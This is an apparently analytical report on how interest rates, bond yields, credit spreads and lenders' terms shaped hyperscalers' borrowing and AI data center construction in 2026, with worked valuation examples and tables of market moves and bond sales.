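Many people who follow the industry think hyperscalers would keep building even if a modest rise in rates made the expected returns look worse. In October 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, said that data center spending was not "especially interest-sensitive" because companies based it on long-run judgments about where investment would pay off (Fortune, 2025). He also noted that actual earnings supported the boom, but that reason is weaker now that the companies need so much outside money.

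Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has made the same case from past behavior. When the Fed began raising rates in 2022, office construction soon fell but data center construction kept surging, according to Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers*. Investors and hyperscalers expected AI to earn more than the higher cost of capital. But ChatGPT came out that year, so the surge doesn't show how much the companies would have built if rates had stayed low. By May 2026, Slok thought fear of missing out had made hyperscalers almost indifferent to higher rates, according to gmt8press' *AI's capital expenditure competition ignores interest rates* (2026).

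The behavior that Powell and Slok described as outside observers can make sense even by the net present value test, because that test should compare building with what would happen otherwise. Suppose a data center would lose $5 per $100 spent at a 9 percent cost of capital. If the company expects to lose $10 of existing profit to a rival by not building, building still leaves it $5 better off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a company with more computing power can train better models and win more customers, whose payments help fund the next generation of models.

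If every company reasons this way, they can all end up with more data centers than their customers will pay for. Van Nieuwerburgh cites 2026 research by Rungcharoenkitkul on this kind of race, in which competition for future profits leads to exceptionally large investment despite great uncertainty.

Interest rates should still matter to a company racing to lead in AI, and in one respect they should matter more, because the profits are further away. A profit of $100 in 15 years is worth $31.52 today at 8 percent and $27.45 at 9 percent. That 13 percent drop is much larger than the effect on the yearly cost of chips. But nobody can estimate the profits from leading in AI in 2041 to within 13 percent. A manager who thinks they might be worth either $50 or $500 today will hardly notice the drop, though it might matter to one who has to show investors a profit by 2029.

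The usual reply is that shareholders can limit what managers spend, as Hoffman (2026) argues in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*. Shareholders can sell, and as Chinn points out, falling share prices raise the cost of capital. But in June, Alphabet's investors calmly accepted its share sale, Semafor reported, even though it would shrink their stake in the company by an estimated 1 to 3 percent and followed a halt to buybacks that had averaged $14 billion a quarter over five years.

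Lenders can also stop a project by refusing to fund it, even if it would be worth building at a rate of 9 percent or even 12. By October, one data center executive had told the Financial Times, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). Such a refusal stops a developer that borrows three quarters of the cost, but a company with as much cash as Microsoft can build anyway.

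## Why technology shares react to bond yields

A company's share price can fall when interest rates rise, even if the company keeps building, because higher yields reduce what its future profits are worth today.

### Why distant profits lose the most value

If investors raise the return they require from 8 to 8.5 percent, a dollar of profit due next year loses about 0.5 percent of its present value. A dollar due in ten years loses 4.5 percent, and a dollar due in thirty years loses 13 percent, because the extra half point applies to every year of waiting.

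The value of a share is the sum over all those years. If the cash available to shareholders grows at a steady rate forever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

value = next year's cash / (r − g)

Here r is the return shareholders require and g is the yearly growth rate. With r at 8 percent and g at 4 percent, a company is worth $25 today for each dollar of next year's cash. If r rises to 8.5 percent, that value falls to $22.22, or 11 percent less. The fall is larger for a company that grows faster, because more of its value comes from distant years.

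| Yearly growth | Value at 8% | Value at 8.5% | Fall | Part of the value due after year 10 (at 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16.67 | $15.38 | 8% | 56% |
| 4% | $25.00 | $22.22 | 11% | 69% |
| 6% | $50.00 | $40.00 | 20% | 83% |

No company can grow at 6 percent forever, since it would eventually outgrow the economy, so the last row exaggerates.

The added interest is tiny compared with the loss in market value. An extra half point on all the debt the hyperscalers have added since 2024 would cost about $1.8 billion a year. Even if they paid that forever, the payments would be worth only a little over $20 billion today. An 11 percent fall in share prices removes $110 billion for every $1 trillion of market value.

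Heavy AI spending makes technology shares slightly more sensitive to yields because it delays the cash shareholders receive. Suppose a company growing at 4 percent spends all its cash on data centers for three years, and its later profits are just large enough to leave its share price unchanged at a discount rate of 8 percent. Raising the discount rate to 8.5 percent then cuts the company's value by 12 percent, compared with 11 percent without the spending. Expected growth is therefore the main reason technology shares depend on yields.

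The effect also depends on how long investors expect higher rates to last. If r rises by a quarter point for two years and then returns to 8 percent, the share loses only about 0.5 percent, compared with 6 percent if the increase is permanent. A single Fed increase that investors expect to be temporary should therefore barely affect these shares, while a lasting rise in ten- and thirty-year yields could reduce their prices sharply.

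The formula does not determine how closely r follows Treasury yields. Shareholders want extra return for the risk of owning shares, but they may accept less extra return when they feel confident. If this happens while Treasury yields are rising, r rises by less than yields do, or not at all.

### Why the cause of higher yields matters

Yields can rise because investors expect the economy to grow faster, in which case companies should earn more too. If r and g both rise by half a point, the gap between them stays at 4 points and the share is still worth $25 per dollar of next year's cash.

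A higher term premium has no such benefit, because investors are only asking for more return on long bonds. Tighter Fed policy is usually worse for shares, because it raises r for a while and is meant to slow spending across the economy, which can also reduce profits.

The dispute over what caused the summer's rise in yields therefore matters to shareholders. If Yardeni is right that the rise mostly reflected growth, technology companies could expect higher profits to offset much of it, but they couldn't if government deficits were the cause. Inflation can also raise profits in dollar terms, but it explains little of the rise, which came mostly from real yields.

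### Share prices and yields from June to October

The table compares six days on which technology shares or interest rates were in the news. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, depends less on technology than the Nasdaq does.

| Date in 2026 | Main reason reported | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | Fed officials projected rate increases | −1.2% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
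| June 23, midday | Expected rate increases | −1.0% | −1.5% | +0.2% |
| September 16 | The Fed raised its rate | −0.4% | almost unchanged | −1.2% |
| October 14 | High inflation, expected rate increases | −1.1% | −1.9% | −0.1% |
| October 16 | Worry about AI debt | −1.1% | −2.1% | – |
| October 22 | Worry about AI companies | −1.2% | −2.6% | – |

A larger fall came on June 5, before Warsh's first meeting as Fed chair. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 4.8 percent, and the technology companies in the S&P 500 lost 5.8 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 slides 4.8% as traders dump tech stocks* (2026). Frenette (2026), in *Interest Rate Jitters Just Crashed the Tech Rally*, blamed nerves about interest rates. The formula gives a 4.8 percent fall only if investors raised r by 0.2 points in one day and expected it to stay there.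 That seems unlikely, because chip shares led a recovery on the next trading day.

The reaction on June 17 is easier to connect to the Fed, because the market fell after officials' projections came out. The Dow had been up 0.5 percent that morning, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 6/17/2026* (2026). But the Dow fell almost as much as the Nasdaq, so the news seems to have hurt shares in general.

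On June 23, technology shares fell much more than others. The Associated Press's *Sharp drops in Big Tech companies pull stocks lower on Wall Street* (2026) attributed the fall to the growing likelihood of rate increases, which traders feared would slow the economy. By midday the memory chip maker Micron was down 10 percent and Nvidia 3 percent, yet more S&P 500 shares were rising than falling. SpaceX was up 5.7 percent, although it was about to borrow money partly for AI.

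Rates can hardly explain all of that. They could account for Micron's fall only if r had risen permanently by more than 0.4 points, and a rise that large would have hurt most other shares too. Technology shares in the S&P 500 had gained nearly 27 percent in three months, so many investors had large profits to protect. The rate news may have prompted them to sell.

In August, reporters again linked falling AI shares to rising yields, as in Associated Press' *AI stocks pull Wall Street further from its record* (2026), published on August 18. Better evidence came the next day, when shares rose after the Treasury announced a step that could ease pressure from the bond market, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026). The step was probably the bond buyback plan. That plan contained no news about AI or company profits, so any reaction to it would have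 to come through yields or hopes that they would fall.

Moadel (2026) reported in *Semiconductor Stocks Slide as Global Bond Selloff Lifts Yields* that Intel was down 3 percent before trading opened on September 1, as bond prices fell around the world. But a rise in yields and a fall in technology shares on the same day can have different causes. On September 14, higher oil prices briefly pushed the ten-year yield to 5 percent, and AI shares fell. Choe, in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, attributed the fall in shares to AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown to protect humanity.

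When the Fed raised its rate on September 16, technology shares did better than most. The market held its early gains after the announcement and weakened only when Warsh repeatedly told reporters that inflation was too high, according to Altoona Mirror's *Stocks dip after Fed interest rate hike* (2026). Even then, the Nasdaq lost less than 0.1 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the Dow. This suggests that technology shares are not always the most exposed to the Fed.

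A surprisingly good economic report on September 23 raised worries about inflation and increased the pressure from the bond market, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026). Investors seemed to fear that higher rates would hurt share prices more than stronger profits would help them. The S&P 500 still reached a record in early October, then fell on five of the next six trading days as the ten-year yield climbed to 5.19 percent.

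The last of those days, October 14, fits the rate explanation well. An inflation report raised expectations of a Fed rate increase, and the Nasdaq fell 1.9 percent while the Dow hardly moved. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026) added that costlier borrowing could slow the construction of data centers. Slower construction would directly reduce sales for a chipmaker such as Nvidia, on top of any change in how investors value its distant profits.

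### When yields fell and shares did not recover

Yardeni linked the fall in yields on October 15 to doubts about AI and economic growth. Yardeni cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, while Gartner projects they will bring in $3.6 trillion.

If investors were worried about growth, shares should have fallen along with yields. Shares did fall during the day, and the Nasdaq came close to a one-month low, but CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributed the fall to fear of rising rates. By the close the Nasdaq was slightly up and the Dow had reached its highest closing level in a month, according to dpa-AFX's *Dow Jumps To Highest Closing Level In A Month* (2026). The Dow's rise is hard to reconcile with fear of a weaker economy. Lower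 yields may have helped shares recover, or bond and share investors may have been reacting to different things.

Shares and yields fell together more clearly in the following weeks. The Nasdaq lost 2.1 percent on October 16, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) attributed the fall to the amount companies had borrowed for AI. The Nasdaq lost another 2.6 percent on October 22, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called "the latest shudder for AI stocks". By November 6 it was in a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent peak, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

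Over the same three weeks, the ten-year yield fell from 5.10 to about 4.84 percent. In the formula, a lasting fall of that size would raise share values by about 7 percent if nothing else changed. The Nasdaq fell anyway, so investors must have come to expect lower AI profits or to want a higher return for the risk. AI shares were still falling on November 19 because investors worried that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

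### Whether technology shares became more sensitive to rates

The 2026 evidence above covers only a handful of market days, too few to show whether technology shares became more sensitive to yields than they were in 2022 or 2023. Reporters also have to name a cause within hours. They tend to write about days when prices move a lot, so days when yields rose but technology shares barely moved get less attention.

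Longer periods avoid some of that bias. Between June 17 and October 14, the Nasdaq rose 2.6 percent and the Dow rose 0.3 percent, while the ten-year yield rose by about 0.7 points. The Russell 2000 index of smaller companies fell 6.5 percent, perhaps partly because smaller companies tend to have more floating-rate debt. In the formula, a permanent 0.7-point rise in r cuts share values by 15 percent. For shares to rise 2.6 percent instead, investors would have to expect about a fifth more cash next year, or lasting growth of 4.8 percent instead of 4. They may also have accepted a smaller extra return for taking risk.

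In 2022 the ten-year yield rose about 2.4 points and the Nasdaq fell a third. The formula gives a 37 percent fall for a rise that large. In 2023 the yield ended about where it began, while the Nasdaq gained more than 40 percent as enthusiasm for AI grew. By this crude comparison, technology shares reacted more to yields in 2022, when the big companies had little debt, than in the summer of 2026, when they were borrowing heavily. Changes in expected profits could account for much of the difference, but the comparison does not support the idea that shareholders could safely ignore the Fed until the borrowing began.

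An event study would be a better test. Researchers measure how much share prices and yields move in the half hour or so around each Fed announcement, when little other news is likely to arrive. They can then compare the average share price move for each 0.1-point surprise in yields across different years. Only seven scheduled Fed meetings in 2026 end before December 9, so even a careful study's answer would be uncertain.

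### How share prices affect spending

Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. If Alphabet's share price falls 11 percent, the company has to sell about 12 percent more shares to raise the same amount. The effect on existing shareholders is small, since a sale that would have cut their stake by 2 percent would now cut it by about 2.2 percent. The same fall could matter a lot to a smaller company that has to fund most of its construction with new shares.

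Technology companies also pay many employees partly in shares. Suppose an engineer is due 2,000 shares, worth $200,000 at $100 each. If the price falls to $89, the shares are worth $178,000. The company can accept the drop and risk the engineer resigning, grant about 250 more shares, or pay the $22,000 difference in cash. Paying cash reduces operating cash flow, which leaves less for data centers.

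Investor pressure could have a larger effect because it can change the spending plan itself. Its influence depends partly on who controls the shareholder votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can sell or complain but can't force a change. Investors can also encourage more spending, even when yields are rising, by rewarding AI expansion with high share prices.

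### Owning both the shares and the bonds

Many investors hold bonds to limit their losses when shares fall. Farran warned in June that this protection was weakening, because AI companies already dominated share indexes and were becoming a larger part of corporate bond indexes. US investment-grade companies had sold $175 billion of bonds that month, 60 percent more than a year earlier, including $25 billion each from Nvidia and SpaceX.

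Suppose investors lose confidence in AI, and ten-year Treasury yields fall by a quarter point because the economy looks weaker. A ten-year Treasury bond gains about 2 percent, which offsets some of the loss on AI shares. But lenders would probably want a wider spread over Treasuries from AI companies. If the spread widens by half a point, the yield on an AI company's ten-year bond rises by a quarter point, and an investor who owns the bond loses about 2 percent on it in addition to any loss on AI shares.

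Investors could protect themselves against doubts about AI by swapping bonds that fund AI for Treasuries, but this would not protect them against higher rates. If Treasury yields rise by half a point and spreads stay the same, ten-year bonds lose about 4 percent of their value, whether the borrower is the government or Amazon, and technology shares could lose 11 percent.

The bonds are still much safer than the shares. If Amazon earns less from AI than investors hoped, its shares may never recover, but its bondholders get their money back in full as long as the company can pay its debts.

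## What lenders charge AI borrowers and how much they will lend

Lenders charge a company extra yield over Treasuries, called a credit spread, for the risk that it can't pay its debts. This spread can grow even when the Fed doesn't change rates. In June 2026, the spread on Oracle's long bonds was about 2 percentage points. When Oracle sold new bonds in early November, the spread on the longest was well over 3 points. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by only about 0.4 points in those months, so most of the increase in Oracle's borrowing cost came from its credit spread.

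### What the spread pays for

Part of any credit spread covers expected losses from default. Suppose a company has a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting in any year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if it did. On average they lose 0.3 percent a year, so a spread of 30 basis points just covers that loss.

Actual spreads are often much wider than that. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, reported that Microsoft sold thirty-year bonds on October 29 at 95 basis points over Treasuries. If default risk alone explained that spread, Microsoft would have nearly a 40 percent chance of defaulting within thirty years, which is implausible for a company with an AAA rating. Most of the spread compensates investors for other drawbacks. Corporate bonds are harder to sell quickly than Treasuries, and in 2026 investors also had to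 absorb a large number of bonds from the same few companies.

That room is limited because many funds cap how much they hold of one borrower or industry. A $10 billion fund with a 3 percent limit can own at most $300 million of Amazon's debt. Once it reaches that limit, it has to sell an old Amazon bond before it can buy a new one, however safe it thinks Amazon is. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) noted in July that many funds already held a lot of AI debt and might have to sell old bonds to buy new ones. These sales raise the yield on the old bonds, which the next new bond then has to match.

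Bond indexes create some automatic demand. An index usually weights each company by its outstanding debt, so when a company borrows more, funds that track the index have to buy more of its bonds. Managers who choose their own bonds can hold less of a large borrower's debt than the index does, but they fall behind the index if those bonds do well. By October, AI accounted for 25 percent of all corporate bond sales, up from 4 percent two years earlier, according to an estimate by the fund-raising adviser Chris Della Fave in The Straits Times.

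Analysts disagree about why spreads on hyperscaler debt widened. JPMorgan strategists blamed the number of bonds, according to Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*. Torsten Slok of Apollo blamed the companies' finances. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* describes his evidence, which was the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Swaps on hyperscalers had become more expensive by September, while those on banks had not, even though banks sell more bonds than any other industry.

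That comparison is weaker than it looks, because banks have borrowed heavily for decades and investors long ago made room for their bonds. The hyperscalers' heavy borrowing is new, and a sudden increase strains a fund's limits. Investors who own too many hyperscaler bonds may also buy swaps to protect themselves, which raises their price.

A rally in Oracle's bonds on June 11 gave some support to JPMorgan's view. Oracle said it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026, and its bonds rallied while its shares tumbled, according to Mutua (2026), in *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook*. The spread narrowed by 0.15 percentage points to 2 points on a bond due in 2041, and by 0.12 points to 2.09 on one due in 2052. Shareholders were clearly not more optimistic about the business, so the prospect of fewer bonds probably explains the rally. But a company that borrows less is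 also less likely to default, so Slok's view could explain part of it too.

### How investors order bonds

When a company sells bonds, its banks suggest a spread and collect orders in a list called the order book, usually within a day. If orders are large, the banks offer a narrower spread, and some investors then reduce or cancel their orders. The cover ratio is total orders divided by the amount for sale.

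The cover ratio can exaggerate demand. An investor who expects to get only a third of an order may order three times what they want. The total can also include orders from the banks running the sale. Alphabet's first Hong Kong dollar bonds drew early orders of more than HK$24 billion in November, but HK$12.78 billion of that came from those banks, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Alphabet wanted to raise at least HK$8 billion, so the cover ratio was 3 with the banks' orders and 1.4 without them.

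The price is a better guide to demand, especially the new-issue concession, which is the extra yield a new bond pays over similar bonds the company has already sold. In the week of Microsoft's sale, its old bond due in 2057 traded at 74 basis points over Treasuries, while its new one due in 2056 paid 95. The 21-point gap costs Microsoft $2.1 million a year on each $1 billion. Not all of the gap is a concession, because the old bond has a low coupon and trades at roughly 78 cents on the dollar. Its buyers have less money at risk if Microsoft defaults, so they can accept a slightly narrower spread.

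### Demand from March to November

| Sale in 2026 | Size | Orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March | $37bn | about $118bn | 3.2 |
| Amazon, July | $25bn | $62bn at the peak, $41bn at the end | 2.5, then 1.6 |
| Alphabet, August | $25bn | about $115bn | 4.6 |
| Microsoft, October | $25bn | more than $100bn | above 4 |

Demand was weakest at Amazon's July bond sale, which surprised investors and came only weeks after Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of bonds. Ma reported that orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer, which matches orders at their peak, but investors had withdrawn more than $20 billion of orders by the end of the sale. Amazon had to pay 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. Orders were about 20 percent higher for the five-year bonds than for the thirty-year ones, so investors were more worried about Amazon's prospects over thirty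 years than about its ability to repay them in 2031.

Other AI borrowers' bonds also fell. In one week in early July, spreads on ten-year bonds widened by 12 basis points for Alphabet and 16 for Meta, compared with an average of 2 for investment-grade companies, according to TrendForce. Slok calculated that the hyperscalers' cover ratio had dropped from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, while the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by about half a point.

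Demand recovered within a month. Alphabet attracted about $115 billion of orders in August but had to pay higher yields (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). It also said it would sell bonds in the US market twice a year, which may have reassured investors who feared another surprise. The $115 billion may be a peak figure, like Amazon's $62 billion. But even if Alphabet had lost a third of its orders, as Amazon did, the remainder would have been about three times the $25 billion it raised.

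Microsoft did about as well in October, when investors ordered more than four times the bonds on offer, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026). Its spreads were 45 basis points on the five-year bonds and 65 on the ten-year bonds. Microsoft had not sold bonds in the US for more than nine years, so probably few funds were near their limit for holding its debt. The spreads widened by 2 or 3 basis points on the first day of trading, after poor news from Amazon and Intel, which gave buyers a small loss of about 0.2 percent on a ten-year bond.

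By these measures, demand was weak in July because lenders wanted higher yields, not because they had stopped funding the largest companies, and they bought heavily when yields were higher. Orders were thinner in smaller markets. In November, Alphabet's Singapore-dollar sale of at least S$1.5 billion drew S$2.5 billion in early orders. Without the banks' own orders, the cover ratio was only 1.1, though more orders may have arrived later that day.

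### Why average spreads stayed low

At the end of November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s in basis points, which is narrow by historical standards. But spreads on hyperscaler bonds had been widening for months. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, called the contrast "a tale of two markets" in *Chief Investment Officer*.

Many buyers of corporate bonds care mainly about total yield. An insurer that has promised its customers 5 percent a year can meet that promise with a bond yielding 5.85 percent, whatever share of that yield is spread. An ordinary investment-grade bond pays about that much at early December's Treasury yields. If Treasuries yielded 2 percent, the insurer would need a spread of 3.85 points to earn the same, and would have to lend to much riskier companies. Brill reports that investment-grade yields were near the 80th percentile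 of their range over the past decade, so these buyers had good reason to accept narrow spreads.

Goldman Sachs had given the same explanation in June, when spreads were at record lows, and asked whether the supply of bonds would at some point overwhelm demand. By November, something like that had happened for hyperscalers, but not for most companies.

The average spread also obscures differences between borrowers. If AI companies made up a tenth of the investment-grade index and their spreads widened by 14 basis points while no others moved, the average would rise by only 1.4 basis points. That would account for most of the 2-point rise in early July.

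The largest technology companies can no longer borrow at nearly the same rate as the US government. Amazon sold three-year bonds at 30 basis points over Treasuries in November 2025, and Meta sold thirty-year bonds at 98 basis points over the month before. A year later, Microsoft paid almost what Meta had paid, despite having the highest possible credit rating. InternetUA reported that early guidance for Microsoft's 40-year bonds was as much as 135 basis points over Treasuries, about the level of similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings. Investors seem to have priced all three companies' bonds more on their status as AI borrowers than on their ratings.

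Among the highly rated companies, Meta's borrowing costs rose the most. In the autumn it agreed to pay 7.35 percent on notes due in 2046. That is a spread of about 2 percentage points, roughly the same as on Oracle's long bonds in June. By September, Queen had seen some bonds rated AA or A trading like bonds rated BBB or even BB, which is below investment grade.

Queen expected spreads to stay wide because the borrowers may hardly care about them. If a company thinks AI will return 30 percent a year or more, another half point of spread won't stop it from selling bonds. Lenders who know this have a reason to wait for higher yields, and their waiting helps widen spreads. Queen and Brill both buy bonds for a living and would benefit from higher yields, but the hurdle rates described earlier suggest Queen is right about the borrowers.

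### Oracle

Oracle has the weakest credit rating of the five hyperscalers and about $125 billion of debt. In February, Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated it Baa2, BBB and BBB, according to Informa Connect. All three ratings are two steps above junk, which is debt rated below investment grade. By November, S&P had lowered its rating to BBB-, one step above junk, while Moody's and Fitch had not changed theirs, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市* (2026).

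Losing one investment-grade rating would probably not remove Oracle from the main investment-grade indexes, which generally use the middle of the three agencies' ratings. If a second agency also cut Oracle to junk, index funds and many insurers would have to sell its bonds, and junk bond funds would have to absorb the debt of one of their largest borrowers ever. Lenders may want a wider spread because of that possibility, even if they are sure Oracle will repay them.

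Oracle sold its November bonds four days after Microsoft, so their coupons give a close comparison:

| Maturity | Microsoft | Oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.20% | 7.45% | 2.25 points |
| 10 years (Oracle: due 2037) | 5.55% | 8.00% | 2.45 points |
| 20 years | 6.15% | 8.65% | 2.50 points |

Oracle's banks first suggested a spread of about 3.6 points on the longest bonds. The final coupon implies about 3.3 or 3.4, so there were enough orders to narrow the spread slightly. Oracle pays about $777 million a year in interest on the $10 billion, at an average coupon of 7.8 percent. All five parts have fixed rates, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The $25 billion sale in February included only one floating-rate part, with a three-year term. Fed rate increases therefore add little to the interest on Oracle's recent bonds.

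Oracle's longest borrowing term also fell, from 40 years in February to 20 in November. Lenders may have been unwilling to lend for longer at a reasonable rate, or Oracle may not have wanted to pay these rates until 2066.

Credit default swap prices rank the companies in the same order. In late October, insuring $1 million of debt for a year cost about $27,500 for Oracle and $11,600 for Meta (275 and 116 basis points), according to InternetUA. If lenders lose 60 percent in a default, as assumed earlier, those prices imply a 21 percent chance that Oracle defaults within five years and a 9 percent chance that Meta does. Both percentages are too high as forecasts because sellers of the insurance also want a profit for taking the risk.

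Oracle's experience also shows how much lenders value a promise to stop borrowing. When the company said in February that it would do only one bond sale in 2026, TwentyFour Asset Management, which manages bond funds, welcomed the news in *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* because certainty about supply lowers spreads. It recalled that an $18 billion Oracle sale in September 2025 had drawn $90 billion of orders but only "initially looked like a success". Oracle repeated the promise in June but broke it by selling bonds again in November, although the amount fit within the $40 billion of debt and shares that it had told investors to expect by May 2027.

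In October Oracle limited itself to raising $20 billion from investors over its financial years 2027 to 2030, excluding refinancing and a $20 billion share sale it had already completed. It used up the limit within a week, half of it by selling shares at $116 each, 11.2 percent below their last closing price. The discount cost the company about $1.3 billion, more than a year and a half of interest on the new bonds. If Oracle keeps to the limit, it will have to fund most of its remaining construction with its own cash and money from customers and suppliers. Pressure from lenders has therefore affected how much Oracle can borrow, which matters more to its plans than the interest rate.

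### SpaceX, CoreWeave and other newer borrowers

SpaceX has an investment-grade rating, but its bonds soon traded like junk bonds. The yield on one of its thirty-year bonds rose from about 6.7 percent at the sale in June to 7.3 percent by mid-July, according to TrendForce. By then, anyone who bought on the first day had lost about 7 percent of what they paid, more than a year's interest.

For smaller cloud companies, the cost of a loan depends mostly on what backs it. CoreWeave's contract-backed debt costs about 7 percent, less than half the rate on its ordinary bonds, because the lenders are in effect lending to CoreWeave's customers. Ordinary bondholders are paid from what is left after those lenders, so their bonds could fall below 80 cents on the dollar in October while CoreWeave kept up its payments. Other specialist cloud companies had to offer more than 9 percent by then, according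 to the Straits Times.

A one-point rise in Treasury yields would raise the interest rate on a company's new bond from 15 percent to 16 percent. Losing a large customer could leave the company unable to sell a bond at any price. For this reason, Queen says, Capital Group avoids companies with a single source of revenue.

### How a data center borrows in its own name

A special purpose vehicle applies the same idea to a single site. A developer or an investment fund usually owns the vehicle and pays for part of the construction, and the vehicle borrows the rest against the technology company's lease. If the vehicle fails, the lenders can take the building and the lease, but they normally can't claim anything else from the owner. Octus, a credit news service, reports that Vantage Data Centers is developing the Texas and Wisconsin sites for Oracle's part of Stargate, a group of very large data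 centers for OpenAI, and that STACK Infrastructure is developing the New Mexico site.

Sometimes the technology company also gives a guarantee, which lets a small developer borrow on a much larger company's credit. In October 2025 TeraWulf, which had mainly mined bitcoin, sold $3.2 billion of junk bonds with a guarantee from Google to fund data centers in New York. It paid a yield of 7.75 percent, or $248 million a year.

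That was still expensive compared with Amazon's debt a few weeks later, when it borrowed for ten years at less than 4.7 percent. Google's parent could presumably have borrowed at a similar rate. The wording of a guarantee matters because, if it covers only the rent on a finished building, lenders still bear the risk that the developer runs out of money before finishing it. By November 10, the price of TeraWulf's bonds had risen to 103.49 and their yield had fallen to 6.73 percent, so investors had quickly become more comfortable with that risk. At that yield, TeraWulf would have paid about $33 million a year less on the same amount of debt.

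The hyperscaler pays more this way than it would by borrowing directly, because the rent has to cover the vehicle's higher interest. In return, it keeps the debt out of its own bond totals, and it may be able to leave when the lease ends.

### If rates or costs rise before the site opens

Construction takes years, so a developer can arrange a delayed-draw loan instead of borrowing all the money at the start. The lender commits to a maximum amount, and the developer borrows in stages as the work goes on. It pays interest on what it has borrowed and usually a small fee on the rest. The interest rate typically floats, and the loan often comes from a private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly instead of buying bonds on the open market.

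Suppose a vehicle is building a $1 billion data center with $200 million from its owner and an $800 million delayed-draw loan at 6.5 percent. It draws the loan evenly over two years of construction. If the rate rises by one percentage point at the start, interest during construction goes up by about $8 million, less than 1 percent of the project's cost.

A 10 percent cost overrun does far more damage. The lender has promised only $800 million, so the owner has to put in another $100 million, which raises its investment by half. A year's delay after the vehicle has drawn the whole loan costs $52 million in interest, with no rent coming in to pay it. The tenant may also have the right to cancel the lease if the building is finished too late.

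Higher rates do more harm when the building opens and the owner replaces the construction loan with a longer one. Say the building earns $95 million a year after expenses, and the new lender wants that to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, which limits them to about $73 million. The amount the vehicle can borrow then depends on the rate and on how quickly it has to repay:

| Terms of the new loan | Maximum loan |
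|---|---|
| 6.5%, repaid over 20 years | $804m |
| 7.5%, repaid over 20 years | $744m |
| 6.5%, repaid over 15 years | $686m |

At 6.5 percent over 20 years, the new loan is just large enough to pay off the old one. At 7.5 percent it falls $56 million short, and the owner has to make up the difference or sell the building. A swap could have protected the owner from part of this shortfall, but not from a wider spread.

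The table also shows why lenders' terms can matter more than the Fed. Shortening the repayment period by five years cuts the loan by nearly twice as much as an extra percentage point of interest does. Brill says lenders increasingly want faster repayment, among other terms. Faster repayment protects them if the building is worth much less in 15 years, when its tenant can leave and its power and cooling systems may no longer suit the latest chips.

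Lenders have also come to prefer finished sites to ones still under construction, and they want stronger leases and more collateral (property they can seize if the borrower doesn't pay). A lease is stronger if the tenant has few ways out of it, or if a parent company with a good credit rating has to pay when its subsidiary doesn't.

Lenders prefer finished sites, but the industry needs most of its money before a site is finished. If lenders won't take the construction risk, it falls on developers and their shareholders or on the hyperscalers. Large companies can pay for construction themselves and borrow against the building afterwards, but a small developer may have to wait or sell a share of the project.

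### Official warnings and lenders' reasons for confidence

In late September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that "the risk of a sharper correction persists". According to the Straits Times, it was particularly concerned that doubts about the pace of AI development or adoption could lower expectations of company earnings. Lower expected earnings would make AI debt riskier and could widen spreads even if central banks were cutting rates.

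The Fed's September minutes also noted the wide spreads on hyperscaler debt. The BIS worried more about "shadow borrowing", which makes it hard for a lender to know how much a company has already promised to pay others.

In a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, Mark Malek of the investment firm Siebert Financial said investors could start to doubt AI debt in general if Oracle missed a payment. Shrinking cash and a possible delay at the New Mexico site were already straining Oracle's finances. A fund that lost money on Oracle might sell its Amazon bonds, which would be easier to sell, and so raise Amazon's borrowing costs too. The limits on sector holdings make this plausible. So far, though, Microsoft has still attracted four times the orders it needed, even though Oracle's spread has widened by more than a point.

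Lenders who remain confident cite the stronger companies' low debt. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thinks fears about credit quality may be overblown, because much of the debt comes from companies with low debt and rising earnings. According to TrendForce, hyperscalers rated A or higher had an average ratio of debt minus cash to earnings close to zero in July, well below the level for investment-grade companies as a whole. That average probably excludes most of the rent these hyperscalers have agreed to pay on buildings that haven't opened yet.

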